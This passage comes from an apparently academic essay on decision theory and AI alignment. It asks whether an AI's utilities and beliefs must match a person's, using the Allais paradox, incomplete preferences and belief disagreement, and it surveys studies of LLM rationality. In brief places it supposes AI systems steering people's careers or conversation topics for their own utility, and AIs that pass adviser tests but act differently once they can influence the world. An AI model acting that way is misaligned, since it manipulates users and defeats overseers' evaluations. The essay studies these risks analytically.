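Critics reply that an agent can avoid exploitation without satisfying the axioms. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Elliott Thornley points out that the money pump for completeness fails against an agent that never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down, and Sami Petersen has turned this into a formal rule for choosing. Adam Bales argues that behaving as an expected-utility maximiser can have drawbacks and bring little benefit, partly because many utility functions are too hard to maximise in practice. Another objection is that the conclusion is empty, since even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function. In the comments on the forum post, one participant questions the argument for independence, because paying to throw a switch and then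 paying to throw it back is a sure loss only if the stated probabilities are correct. Another answers that coins everyone knows to be fair provide enough agreed probabilities to run the argument.

The critics seem right, at least about completeness, but the strict-preference theorem holds either way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who are among the critics, suggest deliberately building AI systems with incomplete preferences, partly because such systems might have less reason to seek power. But if H strictly prefers one lottery to another and A can't rank them, A fails the strict-preference condition on that pair. So when H's preferences are complete, pursuing safety this way means giving up some agreement between A and H.

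### How language models do on the four axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on all four axioms, including models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families:

- *Completeness.* They asked each question twice with the options swapped, for example $100 today or $105 tomorrow. A model failed if it couldn't decide or if its answer depended on the order.
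- *Transitivity.* They asked about all three pairs in a set of three options and looked for cycles.
- *Continuity.* They offered $20 for sure or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. A model should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
- *Independence.* They asked about two options, and then asked again after mixing the same third option into both.

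Across families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering complied more often than models that didn't. Models that answered directly often failed even basic requirements.

The first two tests are informative, but the last two provide weaker evidence than they seem to. Their prompts told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so a model could pass by following the instruction and doing the arithmetic. The sample question for independence offers a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who prefers more money will choose the first, even if their other choices violate independence. The tie-breaking AI would pass the continuity test, because it also switches only once. No finite test of continuity could do better because, as Andrews notes, the axiom has no content for a finite collection of options.

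Choices made without a stated goal are better evidence about independence. When Tak and colleagues gave the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model such choices with reasoning enabled, it switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where their expected values were equal. It also weighted probabilities almost linearly, as independence requires.

Larger models do something similar. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five of nine models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5, took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were 83.5% and 10.8%, while GPT-4o mini took the gamble in more than half of the trials where it had the lower expected value. For eight of the nine, a form of prospect theory fit the choices best. Prospect theory is a psychological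 account of risky choice that can include distorted probabilities, which would violate independence. But part of the better fit came from a preference for the sure option when expected values were equal, which a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser also has.

The best case for models having utility functions is *Utility Engineering* (2025), which collected choices between pairs of 500 described outcomes from 23 models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. The paper also fitted utilities to the choices, and the gap between a lottery's utility and the expected utility of its outcomes shrank as models grew. The fit measures differences in utility by how consistently a model chooses one option over another, so the shrinking gap is some evidence that the same scale also describes larger models' attitudes to risk.

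Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenge that picture. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same statement. On average, models met this standard across all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases, although they picked the better version 97.3% of the time when they compared two versions directly. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4 from 41.3% to 58.6%, but larger models in the GPT-5.4 family weren't consistently more coherent than smaller ones. The test is strict, since each rate comes from 20 trials and one changed answer can make a model fail a case, but the results still suggest that a low rate of cycles on a fixed list of outcomes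 can overstate how coherent a model is.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios without reasoning first. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for several others. (The models scored worst on "independence", from 0.122 to 0.920, but this is a different axiom, about whether adding a third, clearly inferior option changes the odds between the first two.) When the two portfolios were identical, most models also strongly favoured one position on the list. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because the result is the same either way. But when portfolios are only nearly equal, favouring a position could make H worse off, as the preference for red cars did.

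### What a violation means

If A's choices violate transitivity or independence, no utility function reproduces all of them, so there is no v to compare with u, and the constants a and b are undefined. But we can still compare A with H one pair of options at a time. H's preferences contain no cycles, so if A's preferences form a cycle among three options, A must differ from H on at least one of the three pairs. If 1% of triples are cycles, A differs from H on at least one pair in 300. Likewise, if mixing a common lottery into two options reverses A's preference, A differs from H on the original pair or the mixed one. A tester can draw these conclusions knowing only that H's preferences satisfy the axioms.

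It can be less clear which axiom has failed. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) discusses the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern of choices between gambles that most people read as a violation of independence. The philosopher Isaac Levi instead attributed it to incomplete preferences. Either way, A has departed from H, because H satisfies both independence and completeness.

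Passing the tests is much less informative, because an AI that wants the exact opposite of what H wants satisfies all four axioms. Andrews stresses that coherence does not restrict which objective a model pursues.

A researcher can still fit a utility function to imperfect choices, but the result may depend on how the researcher asks. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes in flights, apartments or hotels. They asked the models how much the person would pay for each item, and what price change would make the person indifferent between two offers. If the answers came from a single utility function, and an offer's value was the item's value minus its price, the two kinds of answer would agree. They disagreed by large amounts, even after the researchers averaged over repeated answers.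 An AI could therefore act on a different u depending on which kind of question it used to estimate u.

Even a utility function that fits well may describe only one kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Judges preferred the text written for an outcome the model ranked highly in only 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Yet the models could write better when urged to. In a separate test, where two prompts offered the same outcome but only one added a direct appeal for effort, judges preferred the text written with the appeal 76.8% of the time. If v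 comes from answers to a questionnaire, showing that v = a·u + b establishes that the model answers questions as H would, but not that it works towards what H wants.

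## When the person does not maximise expected utility

So far we have assumed that H satisfies all four vNM axioms, but many people don't. We now drop H's axioms, first independence and then completeness, while keeping A as a vNM agent.

### The Allais pattern

The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known violation of independence in 1953. It involves two choices, which fit our three outcomes if bad is $0, middling is $1 million and good is $5 million:

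| Option | bad | middling | good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice 1, safer | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Choice 1, riskier | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| Choice 2, safer | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| Choice 2, riskier | 90% | 0 | 10% |

Most people take the safer option in choice 1 and the riskier option in choice 2, according to Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*. In both choices, going from the safer to the riskier option takes 11 percentage points from middling and gives 10 to good and one to bad. So the change in expected utility is the same each time:

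0.10·u(good) + 0.01·u(bad) − 0.11·u(middling)

For a person with the usual pattern, this number would have to be negative in choice 1 and positive in choice 2. No utility function can meet both conditions, so a vNM agent can't share both of these strict preferences.

A person can be cautious about money and still maximise expected utility, because vNM utilities come from choices between gambles and so already include caution. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments in which 56–81% of participants were risk-averse about money as evidence that people don't maximise expected utility, but risk aversion alone doesn't show this. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) also notes that expected utility theory can handle risk aversion in this way, but can't handle Allais's pattern.

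Another response is to redescribe the outcomes. Ending up with nothing may hurt more if you turned down a sure million than if you were probably going to get nothing anyway. If those are two different outcomes with different utilities, the choices no longer conflict. This is reasonable when H cares about regret. But if every choice has its own outcomes, almost any behaviour satisfies the axioms, and A can't use what H did in one choice to predict what H wants in another.

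Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how common such violations are. They gave 267 people six Allais-style questions, and 75% violated independence at least once, some in the opposite direction to Allais's pattern. Some of these violations must be errors. If people repeat 80% of their risky choices, in line with the research mentioned earlier, and their errors are independent, about half of people with perfectly consistent preferences would still violate independence at least once. The observed 75% is well above that, but it overstates how many people really reject independence.

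### A person who weights chances

Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982, is a theory of choice that allows the Allais pattern. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a version of it as an account of rational choice. It starts from the formula that wrote expected utility as a sum of steps, and applies a weighting function w to each chance:

u(bad) + [u(middling) − u(bad)] × w(chance of middling or better) + [u(good) − u(middling)] × w(chance of good)

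If w(t) = t, this is expected utility. Suppose instead that H has w(t) = t², so that a 50% chance counts for only 25%, and that H's utilities are 0, 0.5 and 1 as before. Then H's value for a lottery is

0.5 × (chance of middling or better)² + 0.5 × (chance of good)².

This H makes Allais's choices. In choice 1, H picks the safer option, which is worth 0.5 to H, over the riskier one, which is worth 0.495. In choice 2, H picks the riskier option, which is worth 0.010, over the safer one, which is worth 0.006.

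H values a gamble that gives good with probability p, and bad otherwise, at p². Middling for sure is worth 0.5, so H is indifferent between it and a 70.7% chance of good. An even mix of middling and good is worth 0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.625, so H is indifferent between that mix and a 79.1% chance of good.

Now suppose that A respects both indifferences. Set v(bad) = 0, which we can always do by choosing b. Then

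- from middling for sure: v(middling) = 0.707 × v(good)
- from the even mix: 0.5 × v(middling) + 0.5 × v(good) = 0.791 × v(good), so v(middling) = 0.581 × v(good)

Both equations hold only if v(good) and v(middling) are zero. So A must be indifferent to everything.

Strict preferences are even harder to respect. H prefers good to bad, middling to a 70% chance of good (0.5 against 0.49), and an 80% chance of good to the even mix of good and middling (0.64 against 0.625). To share these preferences, A would need v(good) above zero and v(middling) both above 0.7 × v(good) and below 0.6 × v(good), which is impossible. The no-reversal condition allows ties, but then the only solution is v(good) = v(middling) = 0.

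The indifference, weak-preference and no-reversal conditions therefore all leave only the AI that wants nothing, and no vNM agent meets the strict-preference condition.

In the triangle of lotteries, H's indifference curves are arcs of circles centred on the bad corner, and H prefers lotteries farther from that corner. A's indifference lines are straight. If A is indifferent along an arc, its expected utility is constant in more than one direction, so it must be constant over the whole triangle. The same argument applies to any H whose indifference curves bend, or are straight but not parallel.

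If H does not maximise expected utility, A cannot both maximise expected utility and respect all of H's preferences. A can instead copy H's attitude to risk, follow a corrected version of H's preferences, or respect only some of them.

### Copying the person's attitude to risk

If A uses the same weighting function as H, the theorem still holds. H is indifferent between an outcome x and some gamble with a chance p of H's best outcome. The indifference condition implies that A is also indifferent, and both weight that chance as w(p). The calibration proof then works with w(p) in place of p, and again gives v = a·u + b.

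Whether A should copy H is a question that philosophers also ask about people who choose for others. In an example from *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, a patient can either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18. The gamble loses 1.8 years on average, but a patient who values every year equally might still reasonably prefer to lose the two years. Suppose a doctor gambles on this patient's behalf and wins. If the patient dislikes exposure to risk for its own sake, they have still lost something. If caution was only their strategy for getting more years, they got what they wanted, and the case for deferring to their caution is weaker, though it might still rest on respect for how people choose to pursue their goals.

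Clatterbuck and colleagues apply this debate to AI. They think deference is most plausible when an AI represents its user, for instance by sending emails and arranging meetings. An AI that serves more as a tool might do better with a different attitude to risk from its user's. Someone who plays safe with every investment will probably retire with much less money, so financial advisers often offer ready-made portfolios instead of letting clients choose each investment. Some attitudes to risk also endanger other people, so a self-driving car shouldn't copy a reckless owner.

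Copying H also creates a problem when A acts in several steps. Suppose H has an 89% chance of getting middling, and otherwise A must choose between middling for sure and a 10/11 chance of good. A's two possible plans are the options in Allais's choice 1, so in advance H wants A to choose middling. But if A does have to choose, H values the gamble at (10/11)², or about 0.83, and middling at 0.5, so H then wants A to gamble. A needs a further rule for which preference to follow, whereas if H maximised expected utility, H would want the same choice both times.

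In practice, the AI also has to learn H's attitude. Ellis and Huang had Claude Opus 4.5 predict each person's choices in 13 new lottery problems. It was right 65% of the time with no information about the person, 71% with a description the person had written of their own preferences, and 74% with 13 of their past choices. Since people often fail to repeat their own choices, 74% may be close to the best possible. Each additional violation of independence lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points with the written descriptions and 2.6 with the past choices. So people with Allais-type preferences are harder to serve, especially if the AI relies on what they say about themselves. People also couldn't tell which method suited them, since only 56% picked the more accurate one when ties are left out.

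An ordinary expected-utility model with random errors, fitted to the same past choices, was right 75% of the time, and a model with probability weighting did about as well. Treating people as expected-utility maximisers therefore reduced accuracy very little in this experiment. But with only 13 noisy choices per person, the model with probability weighting had little chance to show an advantage.

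Developers can also train an attitude to risk into a model. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) proposes surveying the user, fitting a utility function to the answers, and training the model on the choices that function implies. If the fitted function uses plain expected utility, the model learns the user's caution but not Allais's pattern.

Adjusting the model's attitude to risk with a prompt is less reliable. Tak and colleagues found that, without any adjustment, a reasoning model weighted probabilities almost linearly, unlike an Allais-type user. When they told the model to feel even mild fear, it stopped gambling altogether. Adding a "fear" direction to the model's internal activations had more moderate but less dependable effects.

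### Correcting the person

H might regard their own violation of independence as a mistake, like an arithmetic error. A would then serve H better by following the preferences H would have after correcting it.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider if their choices broke an axiom they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to fit.

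Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design of the earlier experiment and got a different result. That experiment had shown the standard axioms next to implausible ones, which may have made the standard ones look better, and it offered revisions only to people who had endorsed an axiom and then violated it. Herweg and colleagues left out the implausible axioms and let all participants reconsider all their answers. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up both endorsing and obeying the axiom, and as intentional if the person ended up doing neither. Of the violations they could classify, about 70% were intentional. They could also classify almost half of the participants. Of these, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% did so only by mistake, and 52% violated at least one intentionally.

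These lotteries gave people a reason to break the axioms. In one problem, the better lottery offers the same chance of €30 as the worse one and a higher chance of €9. But in 20% of draws, the better lottery pays nothing and the worse one would have paid €30. Someone who fears regret might deliberately take the worse lottery. Intentional violations may therefore be rarer in everyday choices. Still, the experiment shows that a designer has to ask the person whether a violation is a mistake, rather than assume it is.

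Even if H wants to be corrected, it isn't obvious what the corrected preferences are. On a scale where bad is 0 and good is 1, keeping H's judgment about middling for sure gives v(middling) = 0.71. Keeping the judgment about the even mix gives 0.58, and dropping the weighting function while keeping H's utilities gives 0.5. If A can swap middling for a 65% chance of good, it refuses when v(middling) is 0.71 and accepts when it is 0.58 or 0.5. Without correction, H would refuse.

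Health economists often make the last kind of correction. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, they measure how much people value different states of health when no risk is involved, and then maximise the expected total. This makes policy risk-neutral about health, whatever the patients' own attitudes to risk are.

### Keeping only the preferences that survive mixing

The remaining option is for A to respect only H's more robust preferences, the ones that survive when we mix any third lottery, in any share, into both options, as independence requires.

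For our H, we can work out which ones survive. Let d₁ be L's chance of middling or better minus M's, and let d₂ be L's chance of good minus M's. Mix a share t of each into a third lottery N. Then H's value for the mixture with L, minus H's value for the mixture with M, is

(t/2) × (d₁·s₁ + d₂·s₂),

where s₁ adds up the two mixtures' chances of middling or better, and s₂ adds up their chances of good. Since s₁ is at least as large as s₂, the result is never negative if d₁ ≥ 0 and d₁ + d₂ ≥ 0. Both conditions are necessary too. If N is middling and t is small, s₂ is almost zero, so d₁ can't be negative. If N is good and t is small, s₁ and s₂ are almost equal, so d₁ + d₂ can't be negative.

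For a vNM agent with utilities 0, m and 1, the expected utility of L minus that of M is m·d₁ + (1−m)·d₂. This is nonnegative for every m from 0.5 to 1 exactly when the same two conditions hold. So H's robust preferences are the ones shared by all agents with m in this range, and A respects them if its v(middling) is from 0.5 to 1.

For example, H's preference for middling over a 45% chance of good is robust, but H's preference for a 90% chance of good over middling is not. If H faces a 10% chance of getting the 90% gamble and otherwise gets middling, the result is worth 0.494 to H, so H prefers a sure middling, which is worth 0.5.

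This lets A remain a vNM agent without going against any judgment that H would hold in every context. But A will override many preferences that H actually has. With v(middling) = 0.9, A turns down an 85% chance of good in favour of middling, although H would accept any chance above 70.7%. Somebody also has to choose a value for v(middling) between 0.5 and 1, because H's robust preferences don't determine it.

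### A person who cannot compare some options

The same kind of freedom appears when H satisfies independence but not completeness. Suppose H would swap middling for a gamble with at least a 70% chance of good, would keep middling if the chance were 30% or less, and can't decide in between. H isn't indifferent in that range, because someone who was indifferent between middling and a 50% chance of good would accept a 51% chance, and H still can't decide.

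Two utility functions describe this person. Both assign 0 to bad and 1 to good, but u₁(middling) = 0.3 and u₂(middling) = 0.7. H finds L at least as good as M if L has at least as high an expected utility on both functions, and can't compare them if the functions rank them in opposite orders. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) explain in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* that if H's preferences satisfy all the axioms except completeness, with a slightly stronger form of continuity, some set of utility functions represents them in this way.

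Suppose that A has complete preferences and respects every preference that H does have. A must prefer good to bad, so we can set v(bad) = 0 and v(good) = 1. H finds middling at least as good as a 30% chance of good, so v(middling) is at least 0.3. H finds a 70% chance of good at least as good as middling, so v(middling) is at most 0.7. Any number strictly between these works, because v is then a weighted average of u₁ and u₂, and if both functions favour L, so does their average. (At 0.3 or 0.7 exactly, A would be indifferent in some cases where H has a strict preference.)

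So v = a₁·u₁ + a₂·u₂ + b, with positive weights. This is Harsanyi's formula for two people, one with utility function u₁ and the other with u₂. Having a single principal avoids the need to choose weights only if the principal can compare all the options. Danan and colleagues prove the general result for groups. If society respects unanimous weak preferences, each of its utility functions is a weighted sum of functions from the individuals' sets, with no negative weights. The proof needs a technical condition, which holds whenever finitely many utility functions generate each set. They also note that one can replace a society with a single individual whose set combines everyone's utility functions.

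The indifference condition constrained A when H was decided, but it doesn't here. H is indifferent between two lotteries only if they have equal expected utility under both u₁ and u₂, and with three outcomes only identical lotteries do. A can therefore have any utilities. For example, an AI that ranks middling above good, with utilities 0, 2 and 1, has v = 4.25·u₂ − 3.25·u₁. Danan and colleagues show that under indifference alone, each person in a group can likewise have one utility function with positive weight and another with negative weight.

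It can be useful for A to settle the comparisons H leaves open, provided A does so consistently. Suppose A holds a 60% chance of good, trades it for middling, and then trades middling for a 40% chance of good. H can't compare middling with either gamble, so neither trade goes against H's preferences, but together they leave H worse off. An A with a fixed v(middling) would never make both trades.

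On the other hand, A will always resolve H's uncertainty in the same direction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about this, and give the example of an AI that steers people who haven't yet formed a career preference into the careers it ranks highest.

Danan and colleagues point out that preferences can also look incomplete because an observer has only partly identified them. If H knows exactly how good middling is but A has learned only that the answer lies between 0.3 and 0.7, A has the same set of candidates. But in this case one of them is correct, and A could find it by asking.

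### Respecting indecision

A stricter condition would require A to leave unranked any options that H leaves unranked. Kurata and Nakamura study such a condition for groups, which they call Pareto*. If nobody ranks L at least as high as M, society must not either. Their motivating case is a group in which some people think one policy is better than another and the rest can't compare the two. The ordinary Pareto principle doesn't apply, because not everyone prefers the first policy. But nobody ranks the second policy at least as high as the first, so under Pareto* society must not either.

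With one principal, Pareto* requires that if H doesn't find L at least as good as M, neither does A. When H and A both have complete preferences, this is the strict-preference condition. When H is undecided, no vNM agent can meet it. H finds neither middling nor a 50% chance of good at least as good as the other, so A would have to be undecided as well, but a vNM agent's preferences are complete.

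If A's preferences can be incomplete too, then A also has a set of utility functions, and each condition relates that set to H's. Kurata and Nakamura state their results for two or more people, but we can apply them to H by imagining a group whose members all have H's preferences. Assume that A isn't indifferent to everything, and treat functions that differ only in zero and unit as the same. In the example, where H's values for middling run from 0.3 to 0.7:

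| Condition on A | What it requires | Example of A's values for middling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak preference | Every utility function of A's is one of H's | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Pareto* | Every utility function of H's is one of A's | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Both | A and H have the same set | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| If H strictly prefers L to M, A does not find M at least as good | A and H have some utility function in common | 0.6 to 0.9 |

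Both conditions together give a result close to the original theorem, with sets of utility functions in place of single ones. Kurata and Nakamura add Pareto* because the weak-preference condition allows a planner to discard utility functions that everybody in the group considers plausible. An A with v(middling) = 0.4 likewise discards nearly all of H's utility functions.

The drawback is that A is now as undecided as H, and it still has to act when H isn't available to choose. It could ask, wait, or pick arbitrarily as long as it never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down.

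### Do people have preferences to match?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly that people don't have a complete ranking for an AI to match. They cite experiments in which people's preferences are incomplete, and trace this to values that have no common scale. For instance, someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom may not have enough reasons to settle the choice.

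Preferences also depend on context, because the same person has different goals as a parent and as an employee. People often construct a preference only when they face a choice, by evaluating the options in several ways and then, if they can, weighing those evaluations against each other. On this view, the u in the theorem is at best an approximation, and asking the person more questions won't always make it more exact.

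One reply is to apply the theorem to idealised preferences, meaning those the person would have with more thought and information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves favour inferring preferences from how people would act under those conditions. But the theorem requires these preferences to satisfy the axioms, and reflection may not ensure that they do. Many participants in Herweg and colleagues' experiment reconsidered their choices and still broke the axioms on purpose. A person who has thought for years about freedom and security may still be unable to rank them.

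The theorem is safer to apply to one kind of decision at a time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that within a single context, people are usually willing to weigh their values against each other, and that a local utility function can then represent their preferences. If H has one utility function for booking flights and another for planning meals, the theorem gives v = a·u + b in each context, with different values of a and b allowed.

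Those constants matter if A can affect which context comes next. Differences in b were harmless for a language model with no influence over its prompts. But if an assistant adds up its utility across contexts, and b is higher for meals than for flights, it has a reason to steer H towards talking about meals, even if it matches H's preferences perfectly in both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this incentive for systems whose reward depends on context, and suggest giving such a system complete preferences within each sequence of contexts but none between different sequences. The assistant would then rank flights against other flights and meals against other meals, but have no preference about which topic H brings up.

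## When the AI and the person hold different beliefs

The probabilities in a lottery are given, so H and A cannot disagree about them. In most real decisions, somebody has to estimate the probabilities, and an AI's estimates may differ from those of the person it works for. If A must respect all of H's preferences in such decisions, it has to share H's beliefs as well as H's utilities, even when H's beliefs are wrong.

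### Acts and subjective probability

The statistician Leonard Savage developed the standard theory of these choices in 1954. In his theory, a state of the world settles everything the person is uncertain about, such as whether it will rain, and an event is a set of states. An act gives an outcome for each state. For example, going without an umbrella gives a pleasant walk if it stays dry and a soaking if it rains.

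A person who satisfies Savage's axioms ranks acts by subjective expected utility, which for an act f is

Σ P(s)·u(f(s)).

Here f(s) is the outcome of f in state s, and P(s) is the probability that the person gives to s. Mongin (2015) states in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, as before, and that P is unique. We'll write P for H's probabilities and Q for A's.

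### Why the beliefs must match

Suppose that H and A rank acts together with lotteries whose chances both accept, such as flips of a fair coin. If A meets the strict-preference condition, the one-person theorem applied to the lotteries already gives v = a·u + b with a > 0. Now take any event E and compare two options:

- a bet that gives good if E happens and bad otherwise
- a lottery that gives good with a known chance equal to P(E) and bad otherwise

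H is indifferent between them, because their expected utilities are equal. A must be indifferent too, so

v(bad) + Q(E)·[v(good) − v(bad)] = v(bad) + P(E)·[v(good) − v(bad)].

The bracket isn't zero, so Q(E) = P(E). Since E could be any event, A has exactly H's probabilities.

The no-reversal condition also requires A to share H's beliefs if A has any strict preference among lotteries. If Q(E) were lower than P(E), then for any lottery whose chance of good lies between the two, H would prefer the bet and A would prefer the lottery. Under the indifference condition, even an AI that wants the reverse of what H wants must share H's beliefs. Only an AI with no preferences can hold any beliefs, because they never affect its choices.

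Lotteries shorten the proof, but it doesn't need them. If H thinks two events are equally likely, H doesn't mind which one a prize depends on, so A must also think they are equally likely. If H can divide the possibilities into 100 equally likely events, A must therefore give each of them a probability of 1%. An event that contains 30 of them and part of another then has a probability between 30% and 31% for both H and A. Finer divisions narrow this range toward a single value, so H and A must give the event the same probability.

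### The umbrella

Suppose taking an umbrella has utility 0.8 whatever the weather, and going without has utility 1 if it's dry and 0 if it's wet. H thinks the chance of rain is 10%. A has the same utilities as H but thinks the chance is 90%.

| Act | Dry | Rain | H's expected utility | A's expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the umbrella | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Go without | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

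H prefers to go without the umbrella, but A packs it. A has overridden H's strict preference even though they want exactly the same things.

Whether H should mind depends on whose estimate of the chance of rain is better. If A's 90% is better, the umbrella raises H's expected utility from 0.1 to 0.8. If H's 10% is better, the umbrella lowers it by 0.1. The strict-preference condition applies in both cases, so an A that has just seen a storm on the radar would still have to act as if the chance of rain were 10%. That is a strange requirement for an assistant, since assistants are useful in large part because they know more than we do.

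When the disagreement is smaller, A and H often still make the same choice. Going without the umbrella is better whenever the chance of rain is below 20%, so an A that put it at 19% would leave the umbrella at home too. But if the umbrella were worth 0.85, that A would take it and H still wouldn't. For any difference in beliefs, there is some choice that A and H would make differently.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

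An AI that wants H to be miserable has utilities that are the negatives of H's. If it also expects rain with 90% probability, it values taking the umbrella at −0.8 and going without at −0.1, so it leaves the umbrella at home, as H wanted. Judging by this choice alone, we would prefer the hostile AI to the helpful one.

Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In his example, everybody in a small country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end the old way of life and look forward to that. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without disturbing it. Mongin argues that their agreement gives nobody a reason to build the bridge, because they agree for conflicting reasons. He also shows that, in Savage's framework, if two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders and their probabilities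 differ at all, they agree spuriously on infinitely many pairs of acts.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the example of a duel between two gentlemen in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Each man values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83%. Both prefer to fight, so at least one of them is badly wrong about his chances.

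*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) offers one way to screen out such cases. It argues that beliefs can be mistaken but tastes can't, and it counts agreement only if there is some belief that would lead all the parties to the same preference if they all held it. The duel fails this test because two men can't both have an 83% chance of winning. The hostile AI's agreement with H also fails, because H wants to go without only if the chance of rain is below 20%, and the AI wants H to go without only if it is above 20%.

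### Leaving disputed probabilities out

We could instead require A to follow H only where they have no dispute about probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler take this approach for groups. They call an act a lottery if everyone in the group agrees on the probability of each of its outcomes, and they apply Pareto indifference only to those acts. They prove that society's utility function is then a weighted sum of the individual ones, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that society's probabilities are a weighted sum of the individual probabilities. (For several principals with different prior beliefs, Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that Harsanyi's fixed weights fail, because the agent should shift weight over time towards the principals whose predictions come true.)

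With a single principal, this restriction has no effect. No other individual can disagree with H about an event's probability, so every act is a lottery in their sense, and the theorem still makes A adopt H's probabilities. The restriction helps only if A's agreement is also required. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* defines agreed events this way, as those to which the decision-maker and all the individuals give the same probability.

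With that change, the umbrella no longer causes a violation, because H and A disagree about the chance of rain. They can still agree about coins and dice, which give us lotteries with any probabilities we like, so the one-person theorem still gives v = a·u + b. A must share H's utilities but may keep its own beliefs. This seems much closer to what people want from an AI adviser, although it also allows an AI with H's utilities and absurd beliefs.

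Agreement about a probability can be misleading, as Mongin shows with an urn. In a version with just H and A, one ball in ten is white. H and A each draw a ball in private and put it back, and both happen to draw white. Each then gives the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. H has seen one white ball, so the number is even only if A drew white too, and H says 10%. A reasons the same way and also says 10%. They agree that an even number is unlikely, but they drew two white balls, so the number is even. If A hears H's answer, it can work out that H drew white, because otherwise H would have said 90%. A's probability then rises to 100%.

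*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same objection to Gilboa and colleagues' restriction. The restriction can force society to follow a preference that everyone would drop after pooling their information. In our case, A should first treat H's opinions as evidence, and only then ask which probabilities are still in dispute. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* proposes another variant, which limits the Pareto condition to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. With a single principal, someone would have to decide whether H's 10% is reasonable, and A is not a neutral judge.

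### Telling beliefs from tastes

All these remedies assume that we can tell what A believes apart from what it wants. Choices alone may not reveal this. So far, each outcome has had the same utility in every state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows what happens if we drop that assumption. Take any Q that gives every state a positive probability, and multiply the utilities in each state by P(s)/Q(s). Then

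Q(s) × [P(s)/Q(s)] × u(x) = P(s) × u(x),

so every act has the same expected utility as before, and every choice stays the same.

For example, an AI that expects rain with 90% probability could still make all of H's choices, but it would have to count everything nine times as much on a dry day and one ninth as much on a wet day. The umbrella is then worth 7.2 if it's dry and about 0.09 if it's wet, for an average of 0.8. Going without is worth 9 if it's dry and nothing if it's wet, for an average of 0.9. The proof that beliefs must match therefore depends on A's utilities not varying with the state. Even if H and this AI both learn that some states are impossible, they still choose alike, because the expected-utility terms for the remaining states keep their proportions.

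State-dependent utilities are common among people. In an example from *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), we offer a woman bets to find out how likely she thinks her sick husband is to recover. But money may be worth more or less to her if he dies. Suppose it's worth twice as much to her if he recovers, and she is equally happy to win $100 on his recovery or on his death. An observer who ignored the difference in value would conclude that she thinks his chance of recovery is 1/2, when she actually thinks it is 1/3.

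The difference can show in A's behavior if A can influence which state occurs. H doesn't care whether it rains when carrying an umbrella, but the AI that counts dry days so heavily would give up a great deal to stop the rain. According to Baccelli, the prevailing view is that choices reveal beliefs only when the decision-maker has such influence, although Baccelli argues that it isn't strictly necessary. So two AIs could pass all the same tests as advisers and behave very differently once they could act on the world. We could also ask A how likely rain is, but the answer helps only if it reports the belief that A acts on.

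### What the person would prefer if informed

If A packs the umbrella because it has seen a forecast, we could compare its choice with what H would want after seeing the same forecast. The proof works as before, with H's informed probabilities in place of P. A must then have H's utilities and the probabilities H would have given A's evidence.

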